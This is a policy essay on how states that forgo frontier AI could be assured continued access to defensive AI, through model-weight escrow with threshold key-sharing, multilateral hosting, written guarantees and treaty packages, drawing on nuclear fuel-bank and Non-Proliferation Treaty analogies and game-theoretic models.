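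The bank guarantees enriched uranium, not finished reactor fuel. As Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality*, someone must still convert the uranium to another chemical form and shape it for the particular reactor. The recipient also has to get it home from the landlocked country that hosts the bank. The rail route to the nearest seaport runs several thousand kilometres through Russia, so the IAEA needed a transit agreement with Russia's state nuclear company. An AI reserve that stored model weights but left the recipient to find chips and engineers would have a similar gap.

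Some countries that might sell uranium to the IAEA's fuel bank wanted a say over who later received it. The IAEA's staff insisted on buying uranium without such conditions, because a supplier with a veto could block a delivery in the kind of dispute in which the bank is meant to guarantee supply. A government that let its companies deposit AI models abroad would probably ask for the same veto, and a state that forgoes frontier AI would have the same reason to refuse.

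### Microsoft's Swiss repository

Businesses that depend on one supplier's program often use software escrow. The supplier deposits the source code with an independent agent, who must release it to the customer if a listed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. The customer can pay the agent to verify the deposit. The cheapest check confirms that the files are present and readable. In a much better one, the agent's engineers build the program from the deposit alone and see whether it works. If the supplier objects to a release, as it usually can, an arbitrator decides, and a ministry in the middle of a cyberattack cannot wait for that decision.

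In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court to fight any government's order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services.

The promise might not help customers during a short cutoff, because the code could stay in Switzerland while Microsoft fought a lawsuit. Fortune quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, saying that the continuity arrangements would begin "if we ever find ourselves losing". A lawsuit could easily take longer than the June 2026 cutoff of Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days.

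The partners would also need data centres, engineers who know the system, and the keys that sign updates so that customers' machines accept them. Microsoft's arrangements with Bleu in France and Delos in Germany look more useful, because those companies' own staff run its cloud software in local data centres. Kelly, in *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*, lists a continuity partnership with Delos among Microsoft's achievements a year later, but does not mention the repository. Even Delos would still need someone to supply new security fixes.

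American law can still reach code stored in Switzerland. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the June order to Anthropic covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. A similar order to Microsoft might forbid releasing code already in Europe. A German partner could use the code anyway, but would risk American sanctions. An escrow agreement therefore needs the provider's government to license the release in advance.

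Software that a ministry already runs is safer than code it might later claim from escrow, provided the licence allows the ministry to keep running it. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm, considers one form of licence for Windows Server the best protection against disruption. Azure Local, which brings cloud-style services to a customer's own machines, is more exposed because customers need Microsoft's permission to run it fully disconnected, and a government could force Microsoft to end their subscriptions at short notice.

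### What an AI deposit would need

To restore an AI defence, a ministry would need more than the model's weights. A complete deposit would include:

- the weights, and the tokenizer that turns text into the units the model reads;
- the software that runs the model, with the exact version of every component;
- the tools that let the model search code, run tests and write patches;
- the filters and monitoring system, so that releasing the model does not also remove its safeguards;
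- the software for updating the model or training it further;
- a manual, and a set of test tasks with the expected results.

To verify the escrow deposit, engineers who had never worked for the provider would install everything on clean machines with no internet connection. They would then give the restored model and the live service the same test tasks and compare the results.

Uranium can be stored for many years in steel cylinders, but a deposited model would lose its advantage over open-weight models within months. If open-weight models trail the provider's best model by 6.5 months on cyber work, roughly the present gap, they would match a newly deposited copy of that model about 6.5 months later. The deposit's value therefore depends on how often the provider replaces it with its current best model.

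| Time between deposits | Average age when a cutoff comes | Average lead over open-weight models | Chance of having any lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 5 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3.5 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.8 months | 54% |

With yearly deposits, a free download would serve the ministry as well as the escrowed model almost half the time. Quarterly deposits are much better, but they require four verifications a year and give thieves four chances to intercept the weights. A provider that feared leaks could deposit each model three months after release, but under quarterly renewal this would cut the escrowed model's average lead over free downloads from five months to two.

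Computing power is a bigger expense than storage. The sizes of closed models are secret, but if a deposited model needed the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, one copy for each of twenty states would take 1,280 chips. Buying that many and leaving them idle would be wasteful. Operators of public supercomputers could instead agree to free some capacity in an emergency. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts Germany's Jupiter at 24,000 chips, so the twenty copies would use about 5% of it. One copy might not be enough for a large country under attack, and the German government could refuse access. An agreement should therefore reserve capacity in at least two countries and let states practise using it.

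### Five custodians and one key

The provider could encrypt the deposited weights and divide the key among several custodians, so that none of them could release the model alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian receives a different point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Any two custodians can combine their points to find the line and recover the key. The provider can require three custodians by using a parabola instead of a line, or four by using a cubic curve. Real systems use arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, which makes the secrecy exact.

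If any *k* of *n* custodians can release the weights, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block the release. With five custodians, three refusals block it if three custodians must agree, and two block it if four must agree.

In the table, each of five custodians has a 5% chance of leaking its share or losing it to a thief, and a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate release. These figures are invented to show how the two risks move in opposite directions. In the last column, two custodians always refuse, perhaps because they side with the provider's government.

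| Shares required | Refusals that block release | Chance of a leak | Chance of a blocked release | Chance if two always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 6% | 49% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 26% | 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 67% | 100% |

Requiring four shares instead of three makes a leak almost 40 times less likely, but makes a blocked release more than four times as likely. The last column is probably more realistic, since a powerful government would pressure several custodians at once. If two custodians side with it, a release under the three-share rule has a roughly even chance of succeeding.

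The choice of custodians therefore matters at least as much as the threshold. Suppose restraining states hold two shares, neutral countries hold one each of another two, and the provider's government holds the fifth. Suppose also that each neutral country independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to a release, and that the provider's government refuses. If three shares are required, the restraining states need only one neutral country, and the release succeeds 96% of the time. If four are required, they need both, and the chance falls to 64%. The three-share rule would worry the provider, however, because a single dishonest neutral custodian could help the restraining states take the weights without cause.

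Clear release conditions would leave the custodians less to decide for themselves. As with the fuel bank, one neutral official could use a published list to check whether the service had stopped for a reason other than a technical fault, and whether inspectors had found that the state was keeping its promise to forgo frontier AI. If both were true, the custodians would have to hand over their shares within, say, 24 hours. The fuel bank can take weeks over a decision because reactors usually go a year or more between refuellings, but an intruder in a hospital network can do serious damage overnight.

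Anyone who saw the reassembled key could copy the weights and keep them, even if the provider restored its service the next day. The custodians should send their shares of the key directly to sealed hardware, which would decrypt the model without showing the key or the weights to its operators. The machine would need the custodians' permission to restart, so the provider could not stop it by withholding a key. Someone with physical access might still break the seal, which is a reason to put the machine in a country that both sides trust.

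### A data centre with several owners

Escrow helps only after a cutoff. Multilateral hosting would run the service on jointly controlled machines from the start, avoiding the risk of a failed emergency handover. However, a technical failure at the host would affect all users.

Joint ownership can leave one government in charge. Harvey describes the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk, Russia, in which Russia's state nuclear company held 80% of the shares and Kazakh and Ukrainian companies held 10% each. New members would buy shares from Russia's portion, but Russia would always keep a majority. The smaller shareholders received dividends and preferential access to enrichment, but could not outvote Russia if it decided to stop supplying them.

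Spreading the shares more widely may not solve this. SWIFT, the bank messaging company, is a cooperative owned by its member banks around the world. It cut off Iranian banks in March 2012, two days after the European Union banned providing such services to them. As a Belgian company, it had to comply. American senators were also preparing a law that could have punished SWIFT and its directors.

SWIFT reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. European governments opposed this, but SWIFT again suspended some Iranian banks. This second case is more worrying for a jointly owned AI service, because the host's own governments wanted access to continue. A host whose owners all need American banks, customers or chips would find it hard to defy the United States, whatever its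 voting rules.

Location and legal status can give some protection against a cutoff. Holgate, a former American ambassador, argued that the fuel reserve should be outside the six main supplier countries. Kazakhstan agreed to treat the uranium as IAEA property under the agency's jurisdiction, and the plant's staff need permission to enter the store except in an emergency. Negotiating that agreement took nearly three and a half years.

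Germany proposed a stronger arrangement in 2008, in which a state would give the IAEA administrative control over land for an enrichment plant. An existing technology holder would provide the enrichment without showing its partners how the equipment worked, and the IAEA would decide which countries qualified for supplies. An AI company could similarly keep its weights sealed in a data centre while an international body decided who received service. Harvey thought the German plan was a distant prospect because it would have given the IAEA a large new job, and an AI version would probably need an entirely new organisation.

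The staff's nationality matters because American citizens must obey US sanctions wherever they work. A host that relied on American engineers could lose them suddenly, so it would need enough people from other countries who had practised running the system without the provider. Appointing a non-American board is easier but gives less protection. Microsoft (2025) reported setting up a European board of directors made up of European nationals, but the American parent company still owns the business.

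The host would also depend on American companies for most of its chips. A ban on new sales would do little immediate harm, since installed chips keep working and the host could store spares. The harm would grow over several years as chips failed and newer models needed more memory.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that a group of mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to train their own frontier models. They project that a leading training run, which cost about $0.5 billion in 2025, will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, more than most of these countries could keep paying alone. The project might also serve as a multilateral host, but Abecassis and colleagues focus on training and leave the members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

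They also argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single government to keep up a blanket refusal to share. That is plausible, but the same differences could also stop the members from agreeing to help an outsider. To avoid that, supply would have to be the default, and stopping it would have to require a large majority.

The project is a poor fit for a restraint agreement in other ways too. A state that had promised not to build frontier AI could buy the project's services but could hardly help train its models. An American company would also hesitate to deposit its model weights with researchers who were trying to catch up with it. The company could more easily trust a separate operator that only ran models, perhaps on chips rented from the project.

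### Cheaper guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states dependent on foreign AI negotiate standing assurances like those used for energy and defence supplies. The four they list are published criteria for restricting access, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies, none of which requires model escrow or a new data centre.

| Guarantee | What it might have changed in June 2026 | How a determined government could avoid it |
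|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anthropic and foreign governments could have checked whether the reported bypass was serious enough | Interpret the criteria broadly |
| Advance consultation | Allies could have asked for exemptions before the models went offline | Declare an emergency |
| Exemptions for allies | Trusted foreign agencies could have kept their access | Remove a country from the list |
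| Remedies | Customers could have claimed compensation or a replacement service | Delay payment or dispute the claim |

Many restraining states are not American allies, so their exemption would have to depend on keeping their promise to forgo frontier AI. Nuclear supply again offers a model, the "enrichment bond" that the IAEA's board approved in 2011. The supplier's government promises in advance to grant export licences for enrichment if the IAEA certifies that the buyer meets its non-proliferation obligations. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a government for breaking this promise. But a government that refused a certified buyer would find it hard to claim that its reasons were technical. An AI version could cover both the normal service and the release of escrowed weights.

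States may have to make concessions to get such assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in its AI partnership with the United States. States that control something the provider's country needs are in a stronger bargaining position. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Few restraining states have anything comparable.

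A state that forgoes frontier AI can cite the US government's own policy when it asks for escrow. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of important systems. The state would be seeking similar protection.

Written guarantees are most useful against a hasty cutoff, and escrow is most useful against a deliberate one. The June order looks more hasty than deliberate, since officials withdrew it so soon. Consultation and a ready-made list of exempt agencies would probably have helped allies more than escrow in Switzerland. A restraining state should therefore secure written guarantees first, then seek escrow for the few defences it could not go without for a month.

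### Rehearsing a cutoff

States could test most of this with an open-weight model, which has no secrets to lose. Five countries would each hold a share of the key, and a health ministry would use the model through an ordinary hosted service. On a day the ministry did not know in advance, the organisers would switch the service off and measure:

- how long the custodians took to deliver enough shares, including in drills where two had secret instructions to refuse;
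- how long a supercomputer centre took to free the chips and start the model;
- whether engineers from outside the developer could restore everything using only the deposit and its manual;
- how many past incidents the restored system handled correctly, compared with the live service;
- whether a hired team of attackers could steal enough shares to rebuild the key.

The organisers would repeat the drill after each quarterly deposit, with different custodians refusing. They might aim to finish the whole process within 48 hours. If they could not do that with a free model, a company would have little reason to risk depositing a closed one.

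The next stage would use a closed model several months old and require the provider's government to sign the release licence beforehand. A drill cannot show how that government would behave in a real dispute. But if it refused to sign for an old model in a planned exercise, a restraining state should not count on it to allow the release of a new one during a crisis.

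## Whether defensive help can buy restraint

A state could prefer to build its own frontier models even if its supply of defensive AI were guaranteed. The closest guides to that choice are a mathematical model of technology races and the history of the nuclear treaty, though neither concerns defensive AI directly.

### A model of racing and sharing

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, describe a race between two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, and the gap between them is the leader's head start. Somewhere ahead lies transformative AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance of power, but neither state knows how much knowledge it requires. The race runs in rounds:

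1. Each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery.
2. Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
3. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Knowledge that only the leader has is worth twice as much to it as knowledge both states have. Whoever reaches transformative AI first gains in every later round, and the other state loses.

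Under a sharing bargain, the leader hands over one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research. If either breaks the bargain, sharing ends permanently and the race resumes. The bargain therefore holds only if, for both states:

value of keeping the bargain ≥ value of breaking it and then racing

The leader shares some of its exclusive knowledge, but it is sure to win the race and suffers fewer failures because only one state is experimenting. The laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, in exchange for giving up its chance of winning.

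In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 a round and succeeds 40% of the time. Each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, so a leader working alone would need 25 rounds on average. The winner then gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. If the leader is only one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader has too little to fear and won't share. Only when the gap is exactly two do both accept a deal in which the leader shares and the laggard stops racing, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. When they reduced the loser's loss from 4 to 1, the leader refused at every gap. In other cases, where ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up even if the leader shares nothing.

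The bargain can survive without perfect monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but using its discoveries would reveal the research, and so would a failure. If transformative AI is far off or failures are damaging enough, the laggard is better off not cheating. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share something on a fixed schedule. If the leader is unlucky and has nothing new to share, the bargain can end by accident.

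However, neither version keeps both states uninformed at once, and better information still helps sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two AI firms that might slow down to avoid a disaster. When each firm could hide its progress for a fixed time, restraint was harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a larger lead before its rival responded.

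### Why a patch resembles cash

Stafford and Trager also asked whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out. Sometimes it could, but in other cases no deal could begin. The gap grows while the leader pays, and once the laggard is too far behind to race, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to rejoin the race while it still can. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first payment. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

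Neither a patch for a hospital program nor a hosted scanner shows the recipient how to train a frontier model. Both are closer to cash than to the knowledge in Stafford and Trager's bargain. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that a leader could let the laggard use a technology without explaining how it works, but they do not analyse that option. Transferring a model's weights fits their bargain better, since the recipient gets something to build on. But it could also let the recipient resume racing quickly, which the provider wants to avoid.

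Defensive help has one advantage over cash because it also protects the provider from attacks that would otherwise spread. This gives the provider a reason to keep sending patches even after the recipient has stopped being a rival. The agreement's terms matter too. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader continues towards transformative AI alone, while under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the leaders would stop as well. The gap would then grow more slowly, if at all, and the provider's promises might last longer.

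The history of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to the idea that states will accept restraint in exchange for technology. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other states objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build one within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and in the final text of 1968 they promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because the objectors were close enough to a bomb to be worth offering something but not so close that they refused to stop.

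The evidence is mixed on whether civilian nuclear help encouraged restraint. Several cited studies found that states receiving it were more likely to pursue weapons, although one also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Some states also had an ally's promise to defend them, which resembles defensive AI more than a reactor does. The effect of that promise is hard to separate from the effect of the civilian technology.

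### Withdrawal as penalty and threat

A provider wants to be able to stop its help if the recipient secretly starts training a frontier model. A hosted scanner suits this well because the provider can close the account in minutes. But the provider could close it just as easily over a trade dispute or after a change of president. Chatham House warns that even full alignment with the United States or China would not guarantee a country access to the best models in a crisis. A non-allied state that had forgone frontier AI would have even more reason to worry about losing access.

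Suppose the help is worth 10 a year to a state that discounts the future at 5% a year. If the help is sure to continue, its value today is 10/0.05 = 200. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the provider ends it permanently for reasons unrelated to the state's behaviour, its value falls to 10/(0.05 + 0.20) = 40. The 20% is added to the discount rate because it makes each future year's help less likely to arrive.

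This also hurts the provider, because a state that breaks its promise forfeits only the help it expected to receive, so the penalty for cheating falls from 200 to 40. If the state loses 100 through restraint, it should accept the offer only if it expects unjustified cutoffs less often than once in twenty years.

Short interruptions do much less damage. A 20% chance of an 18-day cutoff, like the one in June 2026, would reduce the value only from 200 to about 198, provided attacks came at random. But attacks may well coincide with political disputes. If half the value of the help lay in emergencies, and the provider withheld it in all of them, the state would be left with 100.

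Better technology does not necessarily make the offer more attractive. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A large premium makes access more valuable, but it also gives the United States more reason to restrict it. If the help became worth 20 a year while the yearly chance of losing it rose to 45%, the offer would still be worth 20/(0.05 + 0.45) = 40.

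Making a cutoff less likely adds more value than softening its effects. If an escrowed model kept the help at full strength for one more year after a cutoff, the offer's value would rise from 40 to about 48. Reducing the chance of a cutoff from 20% to 5% would raise the value from 40 to 100. Escrow may be more useful as a deterrent, since a provider has a strong reason not to order a wrongful cutoff if it knows that doing so will release its weights.

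A guarantee must also cover future models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could make promises about its AI credible, points out that a guarantee about one system may fail if that system helps to build a successor that lacks the same limits. Similarly, a promise of access that names only today's model would not cover later ones.

### What the provider has left to sell

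Free models reduce the value of any offer of defensive help. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made the dispute over who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. If a ministry can already get help worth 7 a year by downloading a model, an offer worth 10 a year adds only 3. That extra 3 a year has a present value of 60 if access is secure, but only 12 if the ministry has a 20% chance of losing access each year.

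The offer of defensive help still has some value while open models trail closed ones. It can also include confidential warnings and engineers to install patches, which a downloaded model cannot provide. Repairs still lag behind the discovery of flaws, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes, so the engineers may be the part of the offer that stays valuable longest.

Public patches for widely used software also protect states that refuse to forgo frontier AI. A provider could try to exclude those states by keeping a fix secret, but that would leave its own hospitals exposed. A threat to withhold such patches is therefore not credible, and offering them gives states almost no incentive to forgo frontier AI. The provider can still withhold reviews of a state's own software, early alerts and access to hosted tools.

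Defensive help may also free resources for attacks. If a ministry planned to spend 30 million dollars on scanning its networks and a provider does the work for free, the government can give the money to its hackers. It can also reassign the engineers who would have done the scanning, and they would be even more useful, since skilled people are usually scarcer than money. A well-defended state may also fear retaliation less. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 partly because a protected country might be more willing to strike first.

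This objection is strongest against helping states that already have large cyber forces. A poor health ministry that was never going to buy a scanner saves no money when it is given one. Providers can reduce the risk by sending help that is hard to redirect, such as engineers who replace old hospital servers. Cyber defences also let through too many attacks for any government to count on escaping retaliation.

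### Whose restraint is worth buying

Most states could not build a frontier model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines middle powers as places that host no frontier developer. It treats France and Canada as borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models but use too little computing power to count as frontier developers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own. In Stafford and Trager's terms, many of these states are distant laggards that would stay out of the race even if offered nothing in return.

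China's restraint would be very valuable, but it has capable models and security engineers of its own, so foreign scanners would be of little use to it. China would more plausibly stop developing frontier AI in exchange for the United States doing the same. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar exchange, each accepting a limit of about 6,000 deployed warheads.

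That leaves states in between, especially those that might pool their money and chips to train a model together. They are the most likely to accept restraint in exchange for help, but many are American allies whose agencies already have hosted access without promising anything in return. More access would probably not persuade them. A binding guarantee might, because it raises the value of the same help from 40 to 200 in the example.

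Poor states can offer more than limits on their own AI programmes. A country with cheap electricity could host a data centre where a foreign company trains a model that the treaty prohibits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) treats a similar case as the typical reason for leaving an agreement: a state outside it obtains enough chips to catch up with the leaders. A poor country's promise to admit inspectors and refuse such projects could therefore help keep other states in the treaty. The provider should offer every state the same help in return for that promise. If it gave more to states with larger AI programmes, some would start programmes in order to be rewarded for giving them up.

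Some states might also give up frontier AI without promising to. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing power of their own. This approach needs no inspectors, but a government that has only lost interest could soon change its mind.

### Helping everyone without a bargain

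The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, would not make defence conditional on anything. Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A capability that first needs a world-class data centre may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to bombs needing less and less uranium. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

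Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability spreads, and wants governments to use that time to strengthen defences. They could train power grid operators, build security tools with the best models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. In biology, they could screen DNA orders, monitor outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment and develop broader vaccines. Toner offers these as illustrations, not expert recommendations, and many need no AI. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

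Others have since made similar arguments. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them widely. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems.

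Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes tying help to commitments. Members of a coalition led by the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and work together to keep high-risk systems from non-members. Export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting members that comply. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software.

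O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash as possible benefits, and wants recipients to lead in choosing among them. He warns that a state might leave the coalition and keep the chips or model weights, so benefits must both empower members and be "robust to their defection". Hosted services meet the second requirement well because the provider can end access, but a state that fears an arbitrary cutoff may not find them empowering. Members would also give up less under his plan than under the bargain considered here, since they could go on building frontier AI under safety rules.

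Chips, which Belfield's plan also relies on, are probably a better bargaining tool than patches. A supplier can refuse to sell chips to one country without weakening its own defences, and every state that wants to run AI needs them. A supplier that offered only defensive help would be using much less of its leverage.

Toner's approach is much faster than a treaty. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) notes that Washington and Moscow took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement. It also considers it premature to divide countries formally into AI "haves" and "have nots", and takes no position on an exchange like O'Keefe's. Open models are only six or seven months behind on cyber work, so a provider that withheld basic help until states signed an agreement would probably waste the buffer.

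But strengthening defences does not stop anyone from building more powerful AI. Toner says the argument does not apply to controls on frontier AI itself, or to the danger of AI escaping human control, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want a treaty. Toner also accepts that very fast progress could leave too little time to adapt. Governments could reasonably follow Toner on patches for hospitals and O'Keefe on access to the most capable systems.

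### A package with three parts

A combined agreement could give basic protection to everyone, reserve stronger tools for members, and hold a model in escrow in case the provider broke its word.

| Part | If a member breaks its promise | If the provider wrongly cuts off help |
|---|---|---|
| Public patches, DNA-screening updates and outbreak warnings for all countries | They continue, because stopping them would endanger others | They continue through public channels |
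| Hosted tools, early alerts and visiting engineers for members | The provider suspends them, starting with tools that can attack | The member loses them until the dispute ends |
| An escrowed model | It stays locked | The custodians release it |

A state that cheats can lose only the help reserved for members. Suppose the help is worth 10 a year to a state, with 4 coming from patches and warnings that everyone receives and 6 from help reserved for members. Suppose also that secretly training a frontier model would bring the state a one-off gain of 40. The threat of losing help deters the state only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the value of the help it would lose, exceeds 40.

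| Yearly chance of a wrongful, permanent cutoff | Value of the members' help | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 33% |
| 5% | 60 | 67% |
| 20% | 24 | No chance is high enough |

A provider that makes its help more reliable can therefore accept less intrusive inspections. If the chance of a wrongful cutoff were 20%, the threat of cutting off help would not deter violations even with perfect inspections, and the agreement would need a stronger penalty, such as a ban on chip sales.

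In Stafford and Trager's bargain, a cheated laggard returns to the race, but a state with no AI programme cannot credibly threaten to do that. Escrow would partly replace that threat. Custodians would hold the model's weights and release them to the state if the provider cut off its access, so the provider would risk losing control of a valuable model. However, a state that wanted the weights might try to provoke a cutoff, perhaps by refusing inspectors entry until the provider lost patience. The custodians should therefore release nothing while an inspection is overdue.

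Disputed cases would be the hardest. Suppose inspectors notice a data centre using far more electricity than expected, and its government says the machines are forecasting the weather. The provider could immediately suspend tools that build exploits but keep the hospital scanner running for thirty days while inspectors investigate. The custodians holding the model in escrow should also wait for the result before releasing it, because the provider can restore a suspended account in an hour but cannot take back a model once it has left escrow.

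Some states will leave openly. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. North Korea gave notice under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed its decision, then left in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. A state that left this package would keep its installed patches and whatever its engineers had learned, but it should lose the hosted tools when its notice expires. If it was running an escrowed model on sealed hardware, the custodians could refuse to approve the next restart, but they could do nothing about a copy it had made by breaking the seal.
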